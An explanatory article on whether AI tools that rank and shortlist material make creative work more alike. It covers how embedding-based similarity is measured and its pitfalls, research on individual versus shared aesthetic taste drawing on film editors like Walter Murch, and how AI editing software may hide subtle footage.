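# AI selection and the homogenisation of creative work

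## What homogenisation means and how it is measured

Homogenisation in creative work means that works by different people become more alike than they would otherwise have been. People were complaining that culture was becoming more uniform decades before current AI systems existed. Since the early 2020s, editors, writers, artists and musicians have increasingly used AI both to generate options and to sort, rank and choose among them. Critics argue that these tools, which are few and trained on similar data, pull many people toward the same typical choices and over time weaken distinctive taste.

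Suppose editors at five literary magazines each choose five short stories from the same 200 submissions. If they choose at random, any two editors will have 0.125 stories in common on average (5 × 5 ÷ 200). If they all use software that gives them the same shortlist of ten, and choose at random from that, the average rises to 2.5, or half of each magazine's selection. The increase would be smaller in practice because real editors agree more often than chance. The shared shortlist still makes the magazines more alike, even though the submissions and the editors' tastes haven't changed. This is separate from whether the stories within an issue resemble each other, since each issue would still be varied if the software shortlisted ten very different stories.

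An AI selector is any AI system that filters, ranks, scores or chooses among existing options, whether people or machines made them. A generator is an AI model that produces text, images, music or video. One language model can serve as both, drafting openings for a novelist and ranking submissions for an editor. Many of these models go through preference training, in which they learn from judgements about which of two outputs is better. If the judges tend to favour the familiar (typicality bias), the model can learn that bias too. To compare works in bulk, researchers use a model called an encoder to turn each work into an embedding, a list of numbers. Similar works have embeddings that lie close together.

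### Novelty and diversity

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that much of the disagreement over whether AI enriches or impoverishes culture comes from confusing individual novelty with collective diversity. Individual novelty is how far a single work departs from a reference set, such as everything a magazine has already published, while collective diversity is how much the works in a set differ from each other. Neither guarantees the other. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) point out in *One Tool, One Taste?* that a collection can hold one outlier and ninety-nine near-duplicates, and the near-duplicates don't make the outlier any less unusual.

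The two also need different arithmetic. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on getting varied creative text out of a single model, computes diversity by averaging the distance between every pair of outputs, and novelty by taking each output's distance to the closest item in a reference set. The usual measure of homogenisation is the first of these turned upside down: pairwise similarity, the average closeness of all pairs. For $n$ works with embeddings $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, each scaled to length one, it is

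$$H = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cdot x_j$$

where the product $x_i \cdot x_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To get it, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. A cosine of 1 means that two works point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the measure works. Without AI help, three writers, A, B and C, write stories with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With AI help, A and C write the same stories as before, but B writes one with embedding (0.8, 0.6).

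| Pair | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.79 |

One writer moved, and the average similarity of the whole set rose from about 0.47 to about 0.79.

Now suppose that everything the magazine has published so far sits at (0, 1), the same position as B's unaided story, and that novelty is one minus the cosine similarity with that back catalogue. A scores 1 and C scores 0.2 in both cases. B's score rises from 0 to 0.4, so the average novelty of the three stories rises from 0.40 to 0.53 even though they become more similar to one another. An editor who reads only B's new story will correctly judge it more novel than the old one, but must compare all three stories to see the loss of variety. The same pattern appeared in Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, in which some short-story writers received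 ideas from a language model. Their stories were better individually but more similar to one another.

### What the number can hide

A mean cosine similarity of 0.79 means very little on its own, because the score depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, ran one large sample of Reddit comments through three encoders. Random pairs of comments averaged 0.11 under the first, 0.52 under the second and 0.92 under the third, which had not been trained to judge similarity between texts.

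Length also distorts the score. Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments and cut each to its first ten words, then its first twenty, and so on up to 150. The authors and subjects stayed the same, but the mean similarity score rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under the encoder not trained on similarity, and from 0.452 to 0.612 under one of the two that were. It stayed nearly flat under the other. This is a serious problem for studies that compare a website before and after the release of ChatGPT. On two technical question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, raw similarity jumped after November 2022, but answers had also grown longer. When Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of nearly the same length, the jump was slightly larger than the real one, so length alone could account for all of it. Shared subjects can also inflate the score. In two political forums, similarity between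 comments in separate discussions rose in the weeks of big news events because everyone was writing about the same thing.

Controlled experiments are more reliable, since the groups write the same kind of text at the same time. Liu and Shu re-encoded 293 stories from the Doshi and Hauser experiment and found the homogenising effect with all three encoders. However, one popular correction reversed the effect. It subtracts the average embedding from every story and rescales the result to length one. The AI-assisted stories lay close to the average, so the subtraction left only short vectors, and rescaling them turned small differences into large ones. Comparisons between randomised groups therefore deserve more weight than any trend line, and readers need to know which encoder and corrections produced a figure.

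*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) acknowledges in its appendix that its embedding measures cannot distinguish different wordings of one idea from different ideas. Most general-purpose encoders learn to place texts on the same subject close together, and they capture style poorly. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested 40 ways of representing text on tasks such as telling whether two passages share an author. The best encoders built for style scored about 51 out of 100, while a leading general-purpose encoder scored 35, slightly below a simple count of words like "the" and "of". *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) likewise found only moderate to weak sensitivity to an author's style in French literary prose, though it tested just three authors and machine imitations of them.

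Long fiction complicates this. *FicSim* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected 90 pieces of fan fiction, each over 10,000 words, and used the writers' own tags to score how similar any two were in plot, theme, tone and other qualities. With one commercial encoder, embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.41 with common authorship, but only 0.13 with plot and 0.07 with theme. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to authorial style. Part of it may be subject matter, since some authors keep to one type of story, and the *STEB* tests control for topic where they can. Under either explanation, the embeddings only weakly capture the qualities an editor would name first. Irony is probably the worst case, because a sincere eulogy and a mocking one can use nearly the same words, and training on subject matter doesn't teach an encoder to distinguish them. Sentence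 rhythm is hard to capture for much the same reason.

The score can therefore err in either direction. It would barely move if writers all drifted into one voice while their subjects stayed varied, and it could make writers look homogenised when they had answered one prompt in very different voices. Some researchers respond by using several measures at once. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) treats the diversity of text as something nobody can observe directly, and its design fixed a set of metrics in advance, some based on embeddings and some on counts of repeated phrases. Fixing them in advance at least stops anyone from picking the metric with the most favourable result afterwards.

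### Convergence before generative AI

Showing that work is "more alike than it would otherwise have been" requires a baseline. Boussioux and colleagues measured 73 websites that graduate students had built with one AI tool, each for a different business, and found that most fell into a handful of recurring looks. They acknowledge that they had no earlier set of sites measured in the same way. They also cite work by Goree and colleagues showing that websites had been growing more similar since 2007, partly because designers shared code libraries and had to fit their pages to phones. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much of the resemblance among the 73 sites comes from AI.

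Popular music has the best historical record, but studies of it disagree. *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010 and found less variety in how pitches follow one another, a narrowing range of timbres (the colour of the sound) and rising loudness. *The evolution of popular music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015) analysed about 17,000 songs from the US charts between 1960 and 2010 and found no progressive homogenisation. Diversity fell to a low around 1986, when drum machines and loud guitars dominated, and then recovered as rap arrived. *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (Parmer and Ahn, 2019) found chart hits no more alike in pitch or rhythm than fifty years earlier, but more alike in loudness. These results conflict less than they seem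 to, because the studies used different samples and measured different features. *The evolution of inharmonicity and noisiness in contemporary popular music* (2024) sensibly suggests that such studies support conclusions about the features they measure, not about "the music" as a whole.

A shared trend can also be mistaken for convergence. In *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film*, Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) traced the apparent distance between camera and subject in 5,205 films. As television spread between 1950 and 1975, popular films more than doubled their use of the medium close-up, and prestige and independent films changed in much the same way. Such a shared change need not reduce variety. If all three embeddings in the worked example rotated together by the same angle, the cosines between them would stay the same. Other film studies come closer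 to measuring convergence itself. *The evolution of pace in popular movies* found no systematic link between story structure and pace in films from 1915 to 1955 but a strong one in those from 1990 to 2015, which suggests that film-makers had settled on shared conventions. Change can also go in either direction. *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords* (2013) links an early fall in novelty to block booking, which almost guaranteed that a major studio's films would be shown, and a rise in the mid-1960s to the American New Wave.

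Complaints that shops are becoming more alike go further than the evidence. Leek (2026), in *Temperature Zero for Culture*, compared the food outlets on 640 London high streets and found that two streets picked at random share almost half their mix of cuisines. The streets with the fewest chains were the most distinctive. The study has no data from earlier years, so it shows resemblance and a likely cause, but not a trend. Youngblood and colleagues cite a longer-term study of the board game Go, covering four centuries of recorded play, in which the diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s and then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. That decline began well before any program could beat a professional.

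Chains, shared code and merging networks all produced sameness, or something like it, without generative models. A study that compares 2019 with 2025 and attributes the whole difference to AI will wrongly attribute some of their effects to AI.

### The argument in five claims

Stated in full, the critics' case is a chain, and each link can fail separately.

1. Generators offer typical options. People who ask a model for a story get something close to the common run of stories, and close to what others got.
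2. AI selectors favour typical options. Between a familiar work and a strange one of equal quality, the software ranks the familiar one higher.
3. Many editors share the same few selectors, or selectors whose judgements largely agree. Youngblood and colleagues expect choices to become correlated when many people rely on one model both to propose ideas and to rank them.
4. Editors accept the suggestions. A shortlist that everyone overrules changes nothing.
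5. Repeated acceptance changes the editors' taste, so that they come to prefer what the software would have picked.

The claims lead to different outcomes. If the first is true and writers take what the generator offers, works become more alike even without a selector. If the third and fourth are both true, choices become more alike even if the second is false, because a selector that favoured bizarre stories would still send all five editors the same ones. Loss of taste depends on the fifth claim, which counting similar stories cannot establish. Researchers can test it by removing the shortlist. If the five editors go back to picking five different sets of stories, they had not lost their taste.

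## How editors choose, and how much of taste is personal

Five magazine editors who pick five different sets of stories may have different tastes, or they may be tired or erratic and pick differently again next week. Using software to make their choices more alike would lose a good deal if their tastes differ, but would mostly remove mistakes if they are just inconsistent. Film editing is a useful place to start because several editors can work from the same material, and because one well-known editor has described his decisions in unusual detail.

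### What a film editor decides

Walter Murch edited *The Conversation* and *The English Patient* and was one of the editors of *Apocalypse Now*. In *Your Chair Is Your Enemy*, an excerpt from his 2025 book *Suddenly Something Clicked*, he contrasts his job with that of a book editor. A book editor responds to an author's manuscript, whereas a film editor builds the first version from thousands of shots, guided by the screenplay and the director's notes, and the director then responds to it. Murch therefore describes film editors as "interpretive performers", closer to actors or composers than to people who correct a text.

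The first decision is which take to use. In Boris FX's interview *Walter Murch, ACE, "Suddenly Something Clicked"* (2024), Murch describes a scene that a director shoots seven times from each of four camera positions. The editor then has 28 readings of the same line, with small differences in delivery, lens and angle. Documentary makers have the opposite problem, as Murch told IBC, a broadcasting trade body. They have many events, most of which happened only once in front of the camera, so the main choice is which to show and in what order.

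The editor must also decide where each shot ends. Murch plays the shot at normal speed, hits the stop button when the moment feels right, notes the frame number and does it again. In Web of Stories' *What do frames feel like?*, recorded in 2016, he explains that he trusts a cut if he can hit the same frame two or three times in a row. If he can't, he takes that as a sign the cut belongs elsewhere. He told Boris FX that perhaps two of the 24 frames in a second of film are good places to cut. An editor who goes past the first has to wait, because the viewer has begun a new thought and needs time to finish it. In *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, after Ripley has killed his friend and sunk the boat, the camera looks at the back of his head as he faces the sea, and almost nothing moves. Murch timed the shot by thinking Ripley's thoughts and cutting when they ended.

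In a conversation, the editor chooses whether to show the speaker or the listener, and the next shot can change what a face seems to express. Murch cites the Kuleshov effect, named after a Soviet film-maker, in which viewers who see a shot of a man's face followed by a shot of a bowl of soup take him to be hungry.

For the same reason, nobody can pick the best take of a line by watching the takes alone. In the short article *AI in the Edit Suite*, Felstead, a working editor, calls it a common misconception that editing means finding the best performances and putting them in the right order, since each shot has a relationship with the ones before and after it. *The technique of film editing* (1958) gives an example from Howard Hawks's western *Red River*. A long, very slow shot moves across herds of cattle waiting at dawn. Then a shouting cowhand's face suddenly fills the screen, and about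 a dozen similar shots of other men follow quickly. The shouting gets much of its force from the calm before it. An editor who rated each close-up without seeing the dawn shot could not know how large or loud it should be.

Cutting whole scenes raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Murch tells Seitz (2026), in *Editing As Music*, that the first assemblies of Anthony Minghella's films ran to four or five hours. *The English Patient* originally included a scene in which Kip, a Sikh bomb-disposal expert, hears about Hiroshima and holds the other characters at gunpoint. It seemed to come from nowhere, so they removed it. But Kip falls silent afterwards, and viewers could tell that he had been through something, so the cut created a problem in scenes that had worked well. By contrast, Murch told IBC that a scene in which a man declares his love becomes unnecessary if the actors' looks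 in the previous scene have already made it clear.

Murch is reluctant to judge scenes too early. Lambert, in *In New Book, Walter Murch Explains Editing Secrets Behind 'The Conversation'*, reports that the first assembly of that film ran to four and a half hours, and that about a fifth of the screenplay was never shot. Murch moved scenes around to cover the gaps, partly helped by Gene Hackman wearing the same costume almost throughout. He thinks an editor can't properly have opinions about where a scene belongs, or whether to drop it, before seeing the whole film put together. Sometimes the rest of the film turns out to depend on a scene that looked weak during shooting.

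These demands often conflict, and Murch ranks them. In an interview with ProVideo Coalition about his "Rule of Six", he puts emotion first, then story and rhythm, with continuity (whether objects and bodies match from shot to shot) at the bottom. An editor who follows the rule will use a take with the right feeling even if an actor's hand is in the wrong place. Editors can still disagree about which take has the right feeling. Many say only that they go by intuition. The documentary maker Frederick Wiseman sets himself a stricter test. He says in The Paris Review's *Frederick Wiseman, The Art of Documentary No. 1* that before a film is finished, he has to be able to put into words why he selected each shot. Even then, there may be good reasons for choosing a different one.

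### Three editors and one fight

In 1959 American Cinema Editors, a society of film editors, made *Film Editing: Interpretation and Values*, a teaching film in which three editors assemble the same footage from the television western *Gunsmoke* (American Cinema Editors, *Editing Training Video*). The film blog wagstaffnet (2016) identifies the scene as the fistfight between Marshal Matt Dillon and a brutal buffalo skinner at the climax of the episode "Buffalo Man". According to *Film editing*, a catalogue entry from ACMI, an Australian museum of screen culture, the 28-minute film first shows the unedited shots from every angle, then the three finished versions. The editors left out different shots, shortened the others by different amounts and placed different shots side by side, which changed the dramatic effect of the fight. Film students have been re-cutting the same footage for decades.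 The blog mentions one version that turns the marshal into the villain.

More recently, Murch recut two scenes of *Mr. Turner* (2014) for *Her Name Was Moviola*, a documentary about the editing machine on which he learned his trade. The director Mike Leigh lent him 80 minutes of raw footage from the scenes. Murch told Boris FX that his versions were "similar but different" from those in the released film.

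Both cases show that professionals working from the same footage will produce different scenes, but not how much of the difference comes from taste. Each of the three *Gunsmoke* editors cut the fight only once. If one of them had started from scratch a month later, his new version might have differed from his first as much as it differed from a colleague's. The society was also making a film about the importance of editing, so it had little reason to choose a scene that all three would cut the same way.

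Each editor attempted the *Gunsmoke* exercise only once. Murch's stop-button test does include repetition, and he also has evidence from his work with physical film. When footage first arrived, he would mark the most representative frame in each shot. Long afterwards, when he prepared the film for its final cutting, he found that many of those marks fell within a frame or two of where he had ended the shot. Murch therefore seems to be consistent, but this is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show whether other editors would have chosen the same frames. Separating taste from inconsistency requires many people, each judging the same things more than once.

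### Rating everything twice

Psychologists have done this with pictures. Johannes Hönekopp introduced the method in a 2006 study of faces, and Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied it to abstract paintings. People rate a set of items and come back later to rate the same set again. Leaving aside small effects of the session, the score that person $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

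$$x_{ijt} = m + a_i + s_j + p_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average and $a_i$ is how generously this person scores in general. The appeal that the item has for everybody is $s_j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the lasting extra liking or dislike that this person has for this item. The last term, $e_{ijt}$, covers whatever changed between one occasion and the next, such as mood or attention. Shared taste is the variance of $s$ (how widely its values spread), private taste is the variance of $p$, and noise is the variance of $e$. The private share leaves noise out:

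$$\text{private share} = \frac{\text{private variance}}{\text{shared variance} + \text{private variance}}$$

Suppose that shared taste accounts for 20 units of variance, private taste for 50 and noise for 30. Private taste then makes up 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, of the variance due to taste. Calculating this share requires a second round of ratings. Two different people have only shared taste in common, so their scores correlate at 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20. One person's first and second scores have both shared and private taste in common, so they correlate at 70 ÷ 100 = 0.70. The difference, 0.50, is private taste's share of the total variance. With only one rating each, the 80 units of private taste and noise could not be separated, and nobody could tell whether the raters had different tastes or were guessing.

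Those invented figures are close to real ones. Leder and colleagues asked 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and again a week later. About half rated by their own taste. For the paintings, two women's ratings correlated at about 0.20 on average, while the same woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71. The full breakdown for the women who used their own taste is below.

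| Source of variation in the ratings | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| General generosity of the rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Effects of the session | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The private share is 74% for paintings and 36% for faces. It rises to 79% and 44% if a rater's tendency to give high or low scores overall counts as taste rather than as a habit of using the scale. Hönekopp had found private and shared taste about equally important for faces. The review *Facial attractiveness* finds the same balance across several studies, with roughly a quarter of the variation coming from shared taste, a quarter from individual taste, and half from inconsistency within the same judge's ratings. Leder and colleagues found far less of this noise, perhaps partly because their participants saw every picture once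 before rating anything, which gave them a chance to settle on a standard.

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, that people agree more about faces than about art. Participants rated how pleasing they found each image and, in a separate task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). In both tasks, agreement was high for faces, followed by natural landscapes, and low for architecture and art. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, puts agreement between observers at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. The remaining 92% for art includes noise as well as private taste. But Vessel and colleagues found people about equally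 consistent with themselves in every category, so the low agreement on art doesn't come from people rating art more carelessly. Vessel tentatively suggests that judgements of faces and landscapes have practical consequences in daily life, which lead people to value the same features.

None of these people were professional editors. Leder and colleagues' participants averaged 34.8% on a short test of art knowledge, and the researchers had deliberately chosen paintings that few people would recognise. Abstract art is an extreme case because it gives viewers little common subject matter. A novel or a fight scene has a plot, so shared taste may count for more there. The private share also depends on how similar the items are. *Facial attractiveness* notes that individual taste plays a larger part when the faces are all similar, as with contestants in a beauty pageant. An editor's final decision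 is often a choice among similar items too. By the time a magazine has 20 strong stories left, or a film editor has thrown out the takes with fluffed lines, most of the differences that everyone would agree on are gone. The private share is probably higher at that stage than in the original pile, though the picture studies didn't test this.

### Whether disagreement is error

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the case against expert disagreement in *Noise* (2021). They describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter handled the file. Submitting work to an editor looks rather similar to a writer. If editors' disagreements are mostly of this sort, a tool that made them agree would help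 writers.

The book splits such scatter into the same parts as the equation above. Some judges are harsher overall (level noise), some react in a lasting personal way to particular cases (stable pattern noise), and any judge varies from day to day (occasion noise). Stable pattern noise is the same quantity that Leder and colleagues call private taste. The statistics can't show whether it is a fault, because that depends on whether the question has a right answer. An insurance policy has a cost that the company will eventually discover, so an underwriter who always overprices bakeries is always wrong about them. Kahneman and his co-authors regard lasting differences in matters of taste as acceptable.

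For art, the evidence supports the defenders of taste. In the Vienna ratings of paintings, private taste was about twice as large as noise, so most of the women's disagreements would have persisted a week later. Private taste also seems to be shaped by personal experience. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a study in which even identical twins differed over faces, mostly because of experiences unique to each of them. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* likewise found that relatives' ratings of faces, scenes and abstract images were only slightly more alike than those of strangers, although genes substantially influenced how closely a person's preferences matched the group's.

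But stability is weak evidence of merit. An editor who marks down every story set abroad will do so just as reliably next week, and the method will count that as private taste. Some of an editor's work is also not a matter of taste. There is something close to a right answer about whether viewers can follow the plot after a cut, so if editors keep disagreeing about it, somebody is mistaken. Murch treats much of the job as predicting this kind of response. He calls the editor a sort of ombudsman for the audience, whose task is to think what viewers are thinking.

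Leder and colleagues asked a second group to rate the same pictures by how much they thought people in general would like them. Their average ratings of the faces matched the first group's actual liking almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but for the paintings the correlation was only 0.64. The averages were reliable, so the lower figure was not mainly due to random scatter. People had a poorer idea of what others would enjoy in abstract art. An editor who claims to speak for the audience may be right about a close-up of a face but much less accurate about more unusual images.

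The arithmetic can also be used to check a claim that a tool only removes noise. In the example with 20 units of shared taste, 50 of private taste and 30 of noise, two editors' scores correlate at 0.20. Removing only the noise would raise the correlation to 20 ÷ 70, or 0.29. Removing only the private taste would raise it to 20 ÷ 50, or 0.40. If the correlation rose to 0.6 after the editors adopted an AI selector, removing noise couldn't be the whole explanation. Either their private tastes now counted for less, or they shared a new influence, such as the selector's own ranking.

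### Hume's good judges

David Hume faced the same problem in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He accepted that beauty is a matter of sentiment, yet thought it absurd to treat every preference as equally sound. He relied instead on good judges, who have strong sense and delicate perception, have practised and made comparisons, and have freed themselves of prejudice. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of such people, where they can be found. The editor who dislikes foreign settings would not qualify as a good judge, however steady the dislike, because it is a prejudice.

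Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume uses the story to argue that fine perception responds to something real in the object. Each man also noticed something the other missed, so two tasters with identical palates would have detected only the leather or only the iron.

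Hume also accepted some differences in taste as blameless. A young man may prefer Ovid, the same man at forty Horace, and at fifty perhaps Tacitus. Hume saw no point in arguing about preferences that come from temperament or age, but he doesn't say how much of taste they account for. If the Vienna figures were roughly typical of good judges, the joint verdict would cover the smaller part of what each judge feels about a painting. It would still look very reliable, because averaging enough people cancels out private taste along with the noise. The average rating of the paintings by each group of about 47 women had a reliability of 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though agreement between any two women was only about 0.2.

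The opposing view is that an editor is valuable for seeing the material in a particular way, which a panel's average would lose. Murch's comparison with actors lends some support to this view, since nobody casts a role by averaging the auditions. A review by John Lahr, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives an example from *Apocalypse Now*. The film's hero, Captain Willard, watches in near silence for most of the journey. Murch took Willard's narration from the original screenplay, recorded it in his own voice and laid it over parts of the first half-hour. Francis Ford Coppola, the director, kept the idea and had the narration rewritten. Murch thinks proposing such alternatives is part of the editor's job, because even a well-prepared director can't imagine all of them.

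Joint verdicts also suit editing badly for a structural reason. Suppose three editors are cutting the *Gunsmoke* fight and have three shots available: the marshal's face before the punch, the punch landing, and the skinner on the ground. All three editors think two shots are enough and a third would drag. One keeps the face and the punch, another the face and the fall, and the last the punch and the fall. Each shot gets two votes, so a majority vote on each shot keeps all three and produces the version every editor considered too long. Hume could fairly reply that his critics judge finished works and could avoid this problem by watching the three complete versions and choosing the best, but someone would first have to make three different versions.

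Editors disagree about whether they should have a recognisable style. In CineMontage's *Film Editors Forum*, Reginald Mills hopes that he has none and aims only for perfect timing. Antony Gibbs answers the same question by listing habits, including deliberately unrhythmic cuts that make the viewer nervous. David Lean hired Anne V. Coates for *Lawrence of Arabia* after she cut a trial sequence, and said that he had finally found an editor who cut it exactly as he would have. He was looking for someone who shared his own taste, rather than that of editors in general.

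## Where AI now sorts and chooses material for editors

Walter Murch marks up footage as it arrives and puts off judging scenes until he has seen the whole film assembled. Many editors now start from a transcript, labels or a rough sequence that software has made.

Suppose a documentary maker has 100 hours of footage, including an interview in which somebody asks a farmer whether he will sell his land. He looks out of the window for six seconds and replies, "I suppose so." The pause is the best part of the interview, but most of the software that handles the clip works on words and labels.

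Transcription usually comes first. Miranda (2025), in *Generative Montage*, examined reviews on professional editors' YouTube channels and found that they discussed AI transcription in both Blackmagic's DaVinci Resolve and Avid Media Composer. The editor reads the transcript to find the right moment in the clip. In *Before the First Cut*, a column in *Documentary* magazine, anlen and Cizek report that Premiere Pro, Resolve and several footage management systems also offer tagging, clustering, face recognition and search by meaning. In *Project Blink*, an earlier beta from Adobe Research, users searched for words, objects, sounds or activities and picked a stretch of transcript, which the software turned into a clip. Newer programs also propose the best moments, which editors call selects, and join them into a first assembly.

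| Step | What the editor gets | What drops out of view | How to overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "I suppose so", linked to its place in the clip | The look and the tone of voice | Play the clip |
| Tagging | Labels such as "man", "farm" and "interview" | The hesitation, which has no label | Add a label by hand |
| Clustering | A group of farm interviews | A link to something unlike it, such as a shot of an empty barn | Regroup the clips |
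| Search | Clips that match "selling the land" | Clips that match poorly | Search again, or browse |
| Proposed selects | A shortlist, perhaps with a neighbour's clearer answer | The farmer's answer | Go back to the full interview |
| First assembly | A sequence ready to play | Other orders and other takes | Recut it, or start again |

These tools normally leave the original footage alone, so an editor can overrule any of them. But watching 100 hours of footage takes two and a half 40-hour weeks, and an editor with that much time might not have needed the software. If no label records the pause, a search that relies on labels can't find it, and a shortlist built from that search won't include it. If a producer runs these steps before the editor starts work, the editor may never learn that the pause exists.

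Some tools would remove the pause even if the clip were kept. Miranda's list includes a Resolve feature that deletes silences. In *Micro-Edits*, Tran, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe Premiere plug-ins that shorten them. They think this suits podcasts and social media but not drama, where a silence can carry meaning.

### The first look at documentary footage

For anlen and Cizek, the main danger is that software now goes through the footage before the film-maker does. Documentary editors have traditionally worked from the bottom up, spending weeks, months or even years with raw material and noticing connections nobody had been looking for. AI tools can reverse this by suggesting themes and groupings before the editor has formed any.

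As currently designed, the tools tend to bring up what machines can easily label: clear speech, recognisable faces, repeated patterns and familiar categories such as "protest" or "family". Ambiguous glances, off-camera remarks and quiet domestic life are harder to label, so an editor with a deadline is less likely to come across them. The column predicts that films will become more streamlined as a result, although it acknowledges that commercial demands for speed and clarity were already pushing them in that direction. It also predicts that editors will spend more time refining searches and checking the software's groupings, and less time watching footage they don't yet understand.

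The column argues from practice and doesn't measure how often the tools miss good material, or whether films made with them are more alike. It also compares the software with an editor who has time to watch everything, and many editors don't. A rushed editor without AI would miss quiet moments too. But five rushed editors skipping through the footage would probably miss different moments, while five using the same tagging system would tend to miss the same ones. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of editors the same footage, one group with tags and one without, and comparing how much the editors' choices of clips overlap within each group.

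The column proposes that the tools display their uncertainty and blind spots, show anomalies as well as dominant patterns, and indicate which material remains unclassified. They could also let film-makers switch between an assisted view and an unfiltered one. Listing unclassified material probably wouldn't help editors find the farmer's clip, because it already has good labels and lacks only the one that matters. The unfiltered view would help, but only if somebody had time to watch it.

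### Complete cuts, small adjustments and imitation film-makers

Adobe introduced Quick Cut in February 2026. The tool automatically arranges uploaded or generated footage into a structured first cut, according to Post Magazine's *Adobe introduces AI-powered Quick Cut for video editing* (2026). Users can set the pacing and final length, and keep supporting shots on a separate track, as Digital Camera World's *Empty timelines are daunting* explains. Adobe presents the result as a starting point, and the aim, according to No Film School's *Adobe's New 'Quick Cut' AI Feature*, is to leave the bigger decisions to the editor. These accounts describe how Adobe wants people to use the tool, but don't include figures on how much of the first cut people change.

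Murch waits for a full assembly, but someone who asks for a three-minute video from two hours of material starts with a version that already leaves out almost all of the footage.

The start-up Eddie AI sells a service called Night Shift, which separates interviews from supporting shots, logs the footage and builds a rough cut by morning. The company also promotes improved take selection on its website. Both claims are marketing, since the first comes from *Reimagining Post* (2026), a No Film School podcast episode that Eddie AI sponsored. Research prototypes go further. *EditDuet* (Sandoval-Castañeda, Russell and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one AI agent edits a person's clips according to their written instructions. A second agent either sends back criticism or approves the result, so software determines when the cut is good enough.

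Tran and colleagues, at Cornell University and Adobe Research, chose a more limited role for AI. Their tool starts with a rough cut that already exists and helps the editor adjust it by fractions of a second. Much of this work consists of changing the picture slightly before or after the sound, so that the audience sees a listener while someone else is still talking. The software first works out how far the picture can move without showing lips that don't match the words. Within that window, $W$, the editor can ask it to favour one character, and it chooses the shift $\delta$ by

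$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in W} \left( -d\,\delta + 0.7\,C_{\text{sync}}(\delta) + 100\,C_{\text{dur}}(\delta) \right)$$

A positive $\delta$ means the picture changes after the sound. The editor decides which character to favour. The value of $d$ is +1 if that character is in the outgoing shot and −1 if they are in the incoming one, so the first part of the formula gives them more screen time. $C_{\text{sync}}$ penalises a cut on a frame where somebody is visibly speaking, and $C_{\text{dur}}$ heavily penalises shots that become too short. The formula doesn't rate the acting or compare the cut with other films.

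The tool also suggests cuts that continue a movement from one shot to the next, suggests cuts just before a blink, and offers a gallery of silent reactions. It groups suggestions by reason instead of ranking them by a single score, and applies none until the editor clicks. Tran and colleagues chose this design because people often stop looking when they are given a single "best" answer. They want to automate the search for possible cuts and leave the choice to the editor.

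Sixteen editors tried the new features in two studies, each cutting one short dialogue scene with them and another without. The paper calls the editors experienced, though some had only one year's experience and none was over 28. Logs from nine of them show an average of 19 operations with the features and 51 without. Some of that difference arises because one click can replace several manual trims. The sessions were no shorter, averaging 13.1 minutes with the features and 11.4 without, partly because the editors spent 3.6 minutes looking through reactions. Seven of the nine applied a suggestion, watched it, undid it and tried another, but one made only five operations and relied entirely on the defaults.

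The studies examined effort and exploration, so they don't show whether the editors' cuts became more alike. One participant welcomed the suggestions because "otherwise I would be too rooted in my own interpretation". That could mean the participant escaped a habit or lost a personal taste. The reaction gallery sorts faces by emotion, so it also has the weakness that anlen and Cizek describe. Because of the Kuleshov effect, a face filed under one emotion could seem to express another beside a different shot, and the label makes that use harder to find.

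No Film School's *Eddie AI Launches an Agent Marketplace of Editing Agents* reports that Eddie AI's newest agents are modelled on the work of film-makers including Murch, Thelma Schoonmaker, Ken Burns and Errol Morris, none of whom is affiliated with the company. Each agent makes a new edit and leaves the user's version intact. According to a summary of that report by gen-ai.news (2026), the agents can also give notes on an existing cut, and users can build their own from written instructions and reference documents.

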